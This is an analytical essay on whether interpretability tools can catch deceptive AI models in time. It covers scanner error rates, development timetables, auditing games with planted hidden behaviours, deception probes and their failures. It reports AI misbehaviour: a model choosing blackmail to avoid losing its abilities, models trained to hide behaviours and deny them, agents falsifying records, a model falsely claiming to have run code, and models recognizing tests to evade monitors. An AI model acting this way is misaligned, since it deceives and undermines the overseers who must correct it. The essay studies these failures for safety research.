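If each of the five conditions independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be only about a third. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the conditions can be partly met, but it shows why a good scanner alone does little to settle whether safety research can steer AI progress.

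### What a clean result is worth

Suppose one in ten models trained in a certain way is deceptive (nobody knows the true share), and a scanner misses 5% of the deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are deceptive, and the scanner passes 5 of them. It also passes 855 of the 900 sound models. So 860 models get a clean result, and 5 of those, about 0.6%, are deceptive.

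For any such scanner, the chance that a model is deceptive after a clean result is

$$P(\text{deceptive}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{p\,m}{p\,m+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

where *p* is the share of models that are deceptive, *m* is the miss rate and *f* is the rate of false alarms. If the scanner misses half of the deceptive models instead of 5%, it passes 50 of them, and the chance after a clean result is about 5.5%. The developer started with a worry of 10% and has not quite halved it.

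| Deceptive models the scanner misses | Chance of deception after a clean result | Chance of deception after an alarm | Share of all models that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 68% | 86% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 64% | 88% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% | 91% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 31% | 94% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% | 95% |

The scanner in the bottom row is worthless, because it flags 5% of all models whether or not they are deceptive. But a developer could tell almost nothing from the pass rate about which scanner they had, since this one passes 95% of models and the best scanner in the table passes 86%.

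Even with the best of these scanners, about a third of alarms are false. A company that has spent heavily on a model and knows the alarm may well be wrong has a strong incentive to look for an innocent explanation.

Whether 0.6% is good enough depends on what the model could do. It probably is for a travel assistant. In *Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler considers even a 1–2% chance that superintelligence kills everyone an outlandish risk to accept. The two figures measure different risks, since a deceptive model might never have the chance or the ability to do great harm. But as models become more capable, the chance of deception gets closer to the chance of disaster, so a miss rate that was once tolerable becomes unacceptable.

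### Why nobody knows the miss rate

To measure how often a scanner misses deception, researchers need a set of models that they know are deceptive without relying on the scanner. They can make such models by planting the deception themselves, and experiments of this kind have given encouraging results. But deception planted through a designed training step may be easier or harder to detect than deception that formed gradually over a whole training run, and researchers can't tell which without natural cases to compare.

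Searching ordinary models for natural cases of deception doesn't show how often detection tools miss it. Researchers would learn only about the deceptive models that their tools caught, and would count the ones the tools missed as sound.

To be 95% confident that a scanner misses fewer than 5% of deceptive models, researchers would also have to test it on 59 such models without a miss (0.95^59 is just under 0.05). The models would have to be independent, because 59 close relatives of one model might share a trait that makes their deception easy to detect. In April 2025 Amodei did not think there was solid real-world evidence of even one deceptive model. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 gave researchers real misbehaviour to study, but agents that break into other people's computers are a poor sample of models that show no outward sign of deception.

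It can be hard to tell why a model misbehaves, even when it does so openly. In some laboratory experiments, researchers have induced models to try to kill their operators. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for an international halt, concede on the book's website that such a model may only be acting as it thinks an AI is supposed to act. They write in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* that people can't yet tell this apart from strategic thinking, so engineers can easily dismiss any particular warning, and might even be right most of the time.

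### Sharing the load

No single tool has to do all of this. Amodei noted that interpretability was one of several ways to reduce risk. Alignment training reduces the share of models that are deceptive. Testing and interpretability catch some of the remaining deceptive models before release. Oversight, which includes people and other AI systems watching a model while it works, limits what a deceptive model can do after release.

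Combining several imperfect methods can reduce risk more than one excellent method. Suppose alignment training lowers the share of deceptive models from 10% to 2%. With the poor scanner, which misses half of them, the chance of deception after a clean result is 1.1%. If monitoring then stops four out of five harmful attempts, about 0.2% of released models are deceptive and able to get a harmful act past the monitors, compared with 0.6% for the excellent scanner alone.

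This depends on the methods failing for different reasons. If the monitors fail on exactly the models the scanner missed, they add nothing, and the figure goes back to 1.1%. A model that recognizes when people are watching could defeat several behavioural tests with the same skill, so evidence from inside the model is useful even if it's no more accurate than the tests.

Anthropic planned to combine interpretability with adversarial testing. In *The Checklist*, Bowman called interpretability one of the company's main bets and hoped it would supply some of the strongest evidence that a model was safe. But without near-perfect success, he expected most of the evidence that safeguards were robust to come from experts and automated systems trying to break them. The experts would build misaligned models and test whether these could get past the monitors. Bowman thought such work might matter as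 much as conventional alignment research for now, because its progress was easier to measure.

Bowman also thought the standard would rise steeply. His first deadline is the arrival of AI that can replace people in any job they could do remotely, including AI research. By then, developers would need safeguards strong enough to prevent serious harm even if a model was trying to cause it. They would not yet need perfect alignment, because they would not yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch misbehaviour before it became a global catastrophe. The later deadline is the arrival of systems far more capable than people. By then, someone must have solved alignment "fully, perfectly", or solved an almost equally hard problem such as corrigibility (making a system that lets people correct it). Bowman expected AI systems to do much of the research needed to get from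 the first standard to the second.

### The timetable

A method can steer a dangerous system only if developers are already using it when the system arrives:

$$\text{date the method is ready}+\text{time to put it to use}\le\text{date of dangerous capability}$$

In April 2025 Amodei bet on a full scanner within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, and thought powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates the scanner would arrive three to nine years after powerful AI, not counting the time needed to put it to use. If democracies have a lead of one or two years and use all of it for safety, the scanner would still be one to eight years late. Even on the most favorable dates, with the scanner ready in April 2030, powerful AI arriving on the last day of 2027 and a full two-year lead, it would be about four months late.

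These figures are less certain than the subtraction makes them look. Amodei gave 2026 or 2027 as an early possibility for powerful AI, and he allowed that interpretability could succeed sooner than he expected. The subtraction therefore compares an early date for powerful AI with an expected date for interpretability. If powerful AI comes in 2032, a scanner finished in 2030 would be ready two years early. Anthropic's more modest goal for 2027 would also come much nearer to the deadline than the full scanner. Amodei thought even partial progress would help, because he expected each advance to make problems somewhat easier to find.

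At the pace of spring 2025, the scanner was another five to ten years away and powerful AI was about two years away, taking the later of Amodei's dates. The table shows how this gap would change if work on either or both went faster or slower. It leaves out the time needed to put the method to use.

| Change | Years until the scanner is ready | Years until powerful AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
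| None | 5 to 10 | 2 | 3 to 8 years late |
| Safety research goes twice as fast | 2.5 to 5 | 2 | 0.5 to 3 years late |
| Capabilities grow half as fast | 5 to 10 | 4 | 1 to 6 years late |
| AI makes both go twice as fast | 2.5 to 5 | 1 | 1.5 to 4 years late |
| Safety goes twice as fast and capabilities half as fast | 2.5 to 5 | 4 | 1.5 years early to 1 year late |

Doubling the speed of safety research gains more time than halving the speed of capabilities progress, because more safety work remains. This supports the case for steering. If democracies also give up a one-year lead to allow more time for this research, the scanner would be ready six months early on Amodei's optimistic estimate, but still two years late on his pessimistic one. He proposed something close to this combination in 2025.

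But doubling the funding doesn't double the speed, because some experiments can't start until others finish and new researchers need training. Faster safety research may also speed up capabilities. *Some thoughts on mech interp* argues that a mature science of how models work would probably yield better training methods, and that fixing embarrassing mistakes would attract more revenue and investment to the companies racing to build powerful AI. According to the essay, several people in the field doubt the part about training methods. If the doubters are wrong, and doubling the speed of interpretability makes capabilities grow 25% faster, powerful AI arrives after about 1.6 years instead of 2. The best case in the table's second row is then almost eleven months late instead of six.

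If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, powerful AI will still arrive before the scanner. Suppose the scanner is five to ten years away and powerful AI is two. If AI makes everything ten times faster, the scanner takes six months to a year and powerful AI takes about ten weeks. The gap shrinks from years to months, but far more can happen in each of those months. People may not get any faster, either. If a company needs six months to test a new method, train its staff and persuade its board, that alone takes longer than the ten weeks available. For the scanner to come first, AI would have to speed up safety research at least 2.5 times as much as capabilities research on Amodei's optimistic estimate, and five times as much on his pessimistic one.

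### When AI speeds up its own development

The table assumes steady speeds. Under recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI would help build the next one sooner, so progress would accelerate. In a hypothetical example, the first generation takes 12 months to develop, each later generation takes half as long as the one before, and a thorough safety evaluation takes two months. The first model is ready after 12 months and the second after 18, which leaves time to evaluate each before the next arrives. The third is ready after 21 months, but the fourth follows six weeks later, before the evaluation of the third has ended. From then on, testing falls further behind with every generation.

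Companies can leave a margin in their tests, so that a warning comes some way before the danger and they can keep working in the meantime. In *The Checklist*, Bowman expected AI-assisted research to make such margins unsustainable. Every significant advance would need a new assessment, including advances that outsiders published or that the company noticed in how customers used its models. Evaluations would have to be fast and mostly automatic. He thought systems far beyond human ability might follow within months or years of the first AI able to do all remote work, and that companies would have to prepare for them earlier than seemed natural.

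The halving is only an illustration. A shortage of chips, or experiments that can't be sped up, might slow progress, and Bowman himself wrote of an intelligence explosion "if such a thing is possible". A weaker feedback loop would give evaluators more time, but it would still speed up progress when models were most capable and evaluations mattered most.

### Whether anyone can rehearse the decisive case

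In a passage of their book that Adler quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the greatest difficulty as getting across "the gap between before and after", so they don't think the problem is mainly a shortage of years. The gap separates AI systems that are too weak to kill everyone or to resist people who want to change their goals from systems that could do both. Engineers can test their ideas only on the weaker systems, but the ideas have to work the first time on a stronger one. Adler compares this to landing a spacecraft on Mars, where engineers can only approximate the planet's atmosphere in their tests, although a space agency that crashes a lander can build another.

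If the argument is right, no amount of testing can confirm that a safety method will work on the models that matter most. One response is to watch for early signs that alignment has failed and switch the system off before it can escape. Adler objects that this scheme would also have to work the first time, though he admits he is torn about this. His objection seems right, but the scheme still makes the problem smaller. Engineers can practise shutting down models thousands of times before the first superintelligence exists, although that practice wouldn't include a system that is cleverer than they are and has decided to prevent the shutdown.

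Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that detecting a problem doesn't fix it. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?* they recall several people in the industry, including a few company leaders, telling them that an AI couldn't deceive its makers because its makers could read its mind. They doubt that anyone can read it well enough. Even if researchers had an alarm for deceptive thoughts, developers would probably retrain the model until the alarm stopped, which might only teach the model to hide such thoughts. The alarm wouldn't show them how to make a model that wanted the right things. Developers could use other AI systems to read the model's thoughts, but weak systems would struggle and strong ones would need monitoring too.

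They compare this to hallucination, the tendency of models to state made-up answers confidently. The problem is obvious, but when they wrote, no engineer understood the mechanism well enough to remove it. They expect the parts of a model that produce deception to be even harder to remove. They think the incentive to deceive is real, because a system whose goals differ from its operators' would achieve more of them by working around the operators, and a capable system will tend to notice this.

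Their best-known illustration is the *Titan*, a small submarine in which OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. OceanGate fitted its carbon-fibre hull with sensors to measure strain and detect the sound of cracking. In January 2018 the company's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, warned that the hull could fail within milliseconds and that monitoring wasn't enough. He refused to approve dives with people aboard until someone had scanned the hull for flaws, and OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the sensors recorded a lasting change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. The *Titan* made a few more deep dives safely, but in June 2023 it imploded, killing all five people aboard.

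In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that measurements are of little use without a theory of what they mean, and they think AI research has no such theory. The story fits their argument, but it also supports a more hopeful one. The sensors worked, and Lochridge understood the danger five years early. He asked for a better scan and the authority to stop the dives until he had the results. OceanGate could have decided in advance to ground the submarine if the strain readings showed a lasting change, without needing a complete theory of carbon fibre. AI developers could likewise commit beforehand to stop at certain readings. They would still have to know which readings to choose, and nobody has watched enough models fail to know this for deception.

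### Partial insight and early warnings

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky himself describes a case where seeing a problem led directly to a fix. During a demonstration, a language model wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. The researchers looked at which parts of the model were most active and found associations with the 11 September attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those associations, the model answered correctly, and Yudkowsky applauded.

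So incomplete knowledge of a model can be enough to fix it. Nobody in the room could explain the whole model, but everyone knew the right answer to the question, so they could see at once that the repair had worked. A developer who suppresses what looks like deception can't check the result this way, because the model would give the same answers whether it had become honest or was now hiding its dishonesty. Partial insight is therefore most useful for problems with an outward sign that the model can't easily fake. It can also provide leads. If a scanner flags a suspicious behaviour, researchers can look for confirmation by other means instead of trusting the scanner.

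Other critics question how wide the gap between before and after is. A review in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, finds the book's thesis unproven and lists open questions, including what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. If capabilities grow by small steps, models should deceive clumsily before they can deceive well, and developers would have many failures to learn from. A reply in an exchange in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that conditions in which mistakes are fatal differ from conditions in which they aren't, but argues that the two may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The reply maintains that an argument as abstract as the book's can't show that the move to superintelligence is one of the risky cases.

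That criticism is fair, but an abstract argument can't show that the move is safe either. The machine works in Australia because engineers know which differences could matter, such as the voltage, and can check them. Researchers have no such list for AI, though they know at least one relevant difference, which is that more capable models are better at recognizing tests. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this ability to end the early warnings, as models stop misbehaving where their overseers can see. *Book Review*, a sympathetic review, accepts the book's conclusion only with the word "probably" added. The reviewer wants a good counterargument to show that the problem lacks these features, or that there are methods we can expect to work.

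Layered safeguards are the most practical answer for systems that precede superintelligence. A model that can do great harm but can't outwit everyone watching it has to get past every layer, risking discovery at each one. For such models, the arithmetic of combined safeguards is roughly right, and a scanner that misses half of all deception is still worth having. That arithmetic is much less convincing for systems that could find a weakness common to all the layers, as Bowman admits by demanding a complete solution before they arrive.

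How much anyone learns from weaker models also depends on how long those models remain the most capable. A developer that discovers a new kind of deception needs time to find the cause, change the training and check that the change worked. It could do that several times if the next generation were a year away, but if it were six weeks away, the next model would probably have the same flaw and be better at deceiving.

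## Controlled experiments: can researchers find problems inside models?

The most reliable way to learn how often a tool misses hidden problems is to plant some. Researchers have trained hundreds of language models to flatter users, favour a foreign government or keep a secret, then checked whether people or AI agents could detect it. These investigators have found many of the planted problems with tools that examine a model's internals, but they have often found more by asking the model well-chosen questions. In a large test on behaviour that nobody had planted, three of the leading tools didn't help.

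### How the tools work

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, it computes thousands of numbers called activations, layer by layer, and uses those from the last layer to choose what to write next. The tools below all use these activations.

A probe is the simplest tool. Suppose a researcher records the travel assistant's activations during many true statements and many false ones. With three numbers instead of thousands, the true statements might average (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and the false ones (0.8, 0.9, 0.1). Subtracting one from the other gives *w* = (0.6, 0, −0.3), a direction that points from truth towards falsehood. The probe then scores any new activations *a* by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

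$$s=w\cdot a$$

If the assistant writes "this was the cheapest fare" with activations of (0.7, 0.5, 0.2), the score is 0.42 − 0.06 = 0.36. This is above 0.225, the score of the point halfway between the two averages, so the probe classifies the statement as false. Probes take little compute, but researchers have to know what they are looking for, and a probe detects whatever separates their two sets of examples. If all the false statements were about air fares, the probe may detect air fares instead of falsehood.

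A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples. It converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training minimizes

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\times(\text{number of active features})$$

where *â* is the rebuilt version and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. People, or another AI model, then try to name each feature by looking at the text that activates it. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used one while building a detector for harmful requests. They noticed that a feature for question marks was suspiciously good at separating harmless requests from harmful ones. Only their harmless examples contained questions, a flaw in the data that they might otherwise have missed.

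Circuit tracing links features into a chain of causes. Researchers replace the hard-to-read parts of a model with a more readable substitute that behaves in roughly the same way. They calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer, then drop the weak links. This leaves a diagram, like the one that leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Each diagram explains only one answer to one question, so researchers have to trace many answers to learn how the model handles capitals in general.

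Researchers can check such an explanation by amplifying or suppressing a feature while the model runs and seeing whether the model behaves differently. To do this, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations or subtract it. They call this activation steering, a much narrower idea than Amodei's idea of steering. Astral Codex Ten describes an experiment in which Anthropic led Claude to believe that it would soon lose most of its abilities, and let it find emails showing that the employee responsible was having an affair. As the deadline approached, a direction associated with desperation became more active, and Claude chose blackmail. A probe alone could have shown only that desperation and blackmail were correlated. But amplifying desperation made blackmail more likely, and amplifying calm made Claude more likely to accept the loss.

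An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in English. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues tested one on a model that played Taboo. The model had to lead a user to the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle revealed both the game and the secret word. Natural language autoencoders are similar, but they must also rebuild the activations from their own descriptions. Oracles are hard to evaluate because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains, an oracle may recover the surrounding text and answer from that. If the model has just written "it has leaves and a trunk", an oracle that recovers those words can guess "tree" without detecting any secret.

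In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues added the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding what a model is ready to put into words. It improves on the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they were the last layer's and reads off the words they would produce. The Jacobian lens corrects for what the later layers do by measuring, for each word, how a tiny change in the activations would affect the model's tendency to say it, averaged over many prompts. In one experiment, recounted by Astral Codex Ten, the researchers asked Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. The lens showed "France", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", Claude answered as though the country were China.

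Claude can also name the concepts that the lens finds in it, including ones the researchers inserted. That makes the lens promising for catching plans that a model works out but doesn't state. But a model does much of its processing outside the space the lens reads, as a person can drive a familiar road without thinking about it, so the lens might never detect a deceptive habit that worked the same way.

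### Auditing games

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game, a contest to find a problem planted in a model. They taught the model to please the system that scored its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the problem. Features from a sparse autoencoder helped, but searching the training data by meaning, which requires no access to the model's internals, was a strong alternative. Four teams and one model are too few to give a success rate, and the game can't be repeated with people who have learned the answer.

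Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in December 2024, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. One copy flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes code that passes the given tests without solving the problem.

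The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 sample conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. Both kinds of model often revealed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method only rewarded evasive answers, while the stronger one also penalized confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions produced 56 models.

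The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with its target, and in most audits it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for each pairing of a target model with one of 13 tool sets, more than 11,000 audits in total.

| What the investigator had | Success rate |
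|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus making the target continue plain text, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus making the target write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the target's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any of these three methods without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus amplifying "honesty" inside the target | 22.3% |

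The three best methods take the model out of the role of a helpful assistant, in which it had learned not to disclose its unusual behavior. None of them examines the model's internals. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the investigator made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the clue it needed. None of the tools for examining this model's internals helped.

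Those tools did help on the easiest targets, the models that had learned from documents and had received the milder training against confessing. The success rate on these models rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with the five internal tools. One of the models was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. It succeeded in 14 audits with an activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two methods that don't examine the model's internals.

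The internal tools were much less useful on harder targets. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from sample conversations and had the milder training against confessing, and lowered success by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger training. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which group is most like a future frontier model. If it is the hardest one, the best result in the table greatly overstates how well the tools would work on future frontier models.

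They also found that tools which produced good evidence on their own often did little to help the investigator. Sometimes the investigator ignored a tool. It never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Other tools distracted it, as when models with amplified "honesty" produced false confessions and the investigator pursued them. The investigator could also have the right evidence and fail to understand it. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles.

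The investigator was a small model, and a better one might do more with the same tools, so these results could partly reflect its limits. But the game also made the task easier, because the investigator knew there was something to find and could succeed even if nine of its ten guesses were wrong. A company checking a new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and it would have to investigate all ten guesses. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the game also doesn't measure how often an investigator would report a problem in a model that had none.

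### When a model won't explain itself

One objection to experiments like this is that chatting with the test models works well only because they give themselves away. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Pando* by controlling what the models said about themselves. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a secret rule. In one scenario, a model received ten facts about a car and decided whether to buy it, using a rule based on one to four of those facts. A third of the models explained their rule truthfully, a third gave no explanation, and a third confidently described a false rule based on other facts. An AI agent saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict the model's other decisions.

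When the models' explanations were accurate, they were at least as good as any internal tool. When the models gave no explanation or a false rule, one family of tools, which estimates how much the answer would change if each fact changed slightly, improved the predictions by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. They mostly showed that the model represented the car's colour or price, which it did whether or not these affected its decision.

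This supports Amodei's claim that evidence from inside a model is most valuable when the model's own account is unreliable. But the gain was modest, and the task was unusually favourable because the rule was simple and could depend only on facts from a known list. The models had only about two billion parameters, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the tools would work on much larger ones.

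Researchers can also train models to report their own hidden behaviour. *WaXup* (2026) does this with smaller versions of the AuditBench models. It trains a component that makes each model describe what its training taught it to do, and merges pairs of models, each with its own behaviour, to create extra training examples. With these examples, the component could train for longer without merely memorizing, and it identified the hidden behaviour more often. But it learned from models whose behaviour the researchers already knew, so a model with an unfamiliar kind of flaw would be a harder test.

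### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

By 2025 much of the field's effort had gone into sparse autoencoders, but nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with the features they find. Smith and colleagues therefore asked whether the features could do a practical job better than existing methods. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. They reasoned that if features match the concepts a model really uses, a detector built from a few features should ignore accidental patterns in the training data and keep working on unfamiliar examples.

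The researchers trained the detectors on about 4,000 requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and tested them on 3,850 others from different collections. The test included jailbreaks that weren't in the training data and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one asking for synonyms for the words in a dangerous instruction.

An ordinary probe scored above 0.999 on AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing). The best single feature couldn't separate even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. The team had predicted the opposite. The sparse autoencoder also seemed to lose information, because a probe trained on the rebuilt activations did worse than one trained on the originals.

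Smith and colleagues point out that the comparison wasn't entirely fair. They had used features to clean the probe's training data, as with the question marks, so the probe benefited from the method it outperformed. They also came to doubt their reasoning, because "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts and human judgments, and even a perfect sparse autoencoder might not have a feature for it.

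Other teams reached similar conclusions on different tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at finding accidental patterns in data, where sparse autoencoders had looked most promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team reported that its newer results were "substantially more negative" than its earlier ones. Anthropic researchers, by contrast, found that features had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology, because they could pick up signs from anywhere in the prompt. However, Smith and colleagues point out that in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, features used this way sometimes beat probes that read a single token but didn't consistently beat a more elaborate kind of probe.

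As a result, the DeepMind team reduced its research on sparse autoencoders but kept them for exploring unexplained failures. It thought companies could already use probes to monitor models for unsafe behaviour using little compute.

### Probes for deception

Detecting a harmful request is easier than detecting a deceptive model, since the harm is in the text the user typed. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that falsified or concealed things under pressure. The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979, but at a threshold that flagged 2% of harmless steps, it caught only 56.8% of the sessions that contained falsification. At a threshold that flagged 1%, it caught 18.9%.

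If errors were independent, a harmless session of 50 steps would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% setting, and a 39% chance at the 1% setting. At those rates, a company could use the probe to decide which sessions a person or a stronger AI should read, but not to stop an agent automatically. The experiment also provides only limited evidence about hidden thoughts, because the deceptive agent was a Gemini model and the researchers obtained the activations by replaying its sessions through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash. The probe was therefore responding to signs of falsification in the session record, as GLM-4.7-Flash represented it.

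It can be hard to tell what a deception probe has learned. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on neutrally written examples failed after trivial changes of style. Adding examples in just four styles made them work on styles they had never seen. But the probes still detected whether a model was operating under instructions to deceive, not whether it had deceived anyone. This might reveal a bad intention before it succeeds, but a model made deceptive by its training would have no such instructions.

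Deception may not have a single pattern that a probe can find. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the instructions used to produce the training examples explained about 71% of the differences in performance. The best all-purpose probe was only slightly better than the standard one. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved the score more than three times as much, although the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. So a bank that fears one kind of fraud by its agents could build a useful probe for it. But Amodei worried about forms of deception that nobody had anticipated, and specialized probes are weakest against those.

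Amodei's warning against training on a scanner's readings also applies to probes. Astral Codex Ten explains that penalizing one direction in a model's activations during training can lead the model to represent the same concept in another direction.

### Planted problems and natural ones

These experiments are useful for steering AI only if tools that find planted problems also find natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on thousands of odd behaviors that nobody had trained into the models. For example, Gemma 3 27B got the output of a line of code wrong because two settings were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the settings "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

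The researchers gave an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, such as this renaming, and asked whether the edit would change the target model's behaviour. Sometimes the agent could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder on the target model. None of the three improved its predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for agents from three companies, and it didn't change after another AI model spent a night trying to find better settings and instructions for each tool. The main agent was Claude Opus 4.8, which is far more capable than the investigator in AuditBench, so a weak investigator can't fully explain disappointing results.

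Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviours are easier because they leave something out of place. If a model is discussing the weather and its activations contain "tree", an auditor has a clue. The coding error left nothing strange to notice. The tools' output usually included both the names and the mistake, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The natural language autoencoder's output did so for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour.

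This doesn't show that the tools are useless on natural problems. The agent could read activations but not alter them, because amplifying or suppressing features would have been close to running the experiment whose outcome it had to predict. And anyone can find the cause of the coding error by editing the prompt, whereas interpretability is most needed when no such check is available. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but they consider failing on questions with known answers a bad sign for harder questions.

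Some researchers defend the tools as a source of ideas to check by other means. Karvonen and colleagues found that, in four published examples of this use, an AI model could have guessed the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This finding is weaker evidence than the main experiment, since many discoveries look guessable in hindsight.

How easily a planted problem can be found depends greatly on how it was planted. For *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues built 61 small models that believed false facts about baking cakes, preferred Italian food or brought up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that examine a model's internals found the same quirk easily in some models and hardly at all in others. The quirk was often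 harder to find when the researchers mixed it into a model's normal training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards. It was harder still when one model acquired the quirk by imitating another.

Experiments with planted flaws can also underestimate the tools. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that planting a behaviour can damage a model. Some of the car-buying models from *Pando* had become noticeably worse at conversation, and their reasoning no longer resembled that of the original model. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them more gently, the logit lens's results improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the lens's poor results in *Pando*. Success on a planted flaw shows that a tool can work, but neither success nor failure gives a reliable estimate of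 how well it would work on a natural flaw in a frontier model.

### A test with no trigger

The most encouraging result on natural problems came in November 2026, from a method that doesn't interpret activations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that bringing out a behaviour a model already has takes less training than teaching it a new one. The researchers train the model on obvious examples of a suspected behaviour but let only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable parameters change. If the model quickly begins to misbehave in general, it probably had the tendency already.

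The researchers first tried this method on five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for instance by failing to warn users of obvious dangers, but only when its instructions said that nobody would review its answers. None of ten ways of tricking the models into revealing themselves distinguished the bad model from the good one. The new method did so in all five pairs without using that instruction. It worked only when the right share of each model's numbers could change. With too few, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned to misbehave.

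The method also worked on a problem that arose naturally. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open Chinese model, sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Another team had needed a large automated search to find prompts that triggered these false claims, and the same search found none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour, changing only 5% of the trainable numbers. This produced 64% of the effect of training them all for the false claims about code, and none of the effect for the other two behaviours.

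Having to guess when a model will misbehave is a serious obstacle for ordinary tests, but an auditor using this method doesn't need to. They still have to guess what the model might do, and they need a behaviour or model they believe to be sound for comparison. The method also requires permission to train a copy of the model, which an outside auditor may not have. Kane and colleagues didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit, so nobody knows whether it would find more than a patient investigator with good prompts.

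### Whether to understand models or just use the tools

Results like these divided researchers over what interpretability is for. In early May 2025, within two weeks of Amodei's essay, Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied with *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025). He argued that neither interpretability nor any other current line of research would produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence, but he still wanted interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

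Nanda once believed that looking inside a model was the only reliable way to catch a deceptive AI. He later came to think that people who argued this held other methods to a standard that interpretability couldn't meet either. A model can fake good behaviour in a test, but an interpretability tool also makes errors, so a researcher who finds no sign of deception can't tell whether there was none or the tool missed it. Nobody knows how much of a model one would have to understand to be sure it wasn't deceptive.

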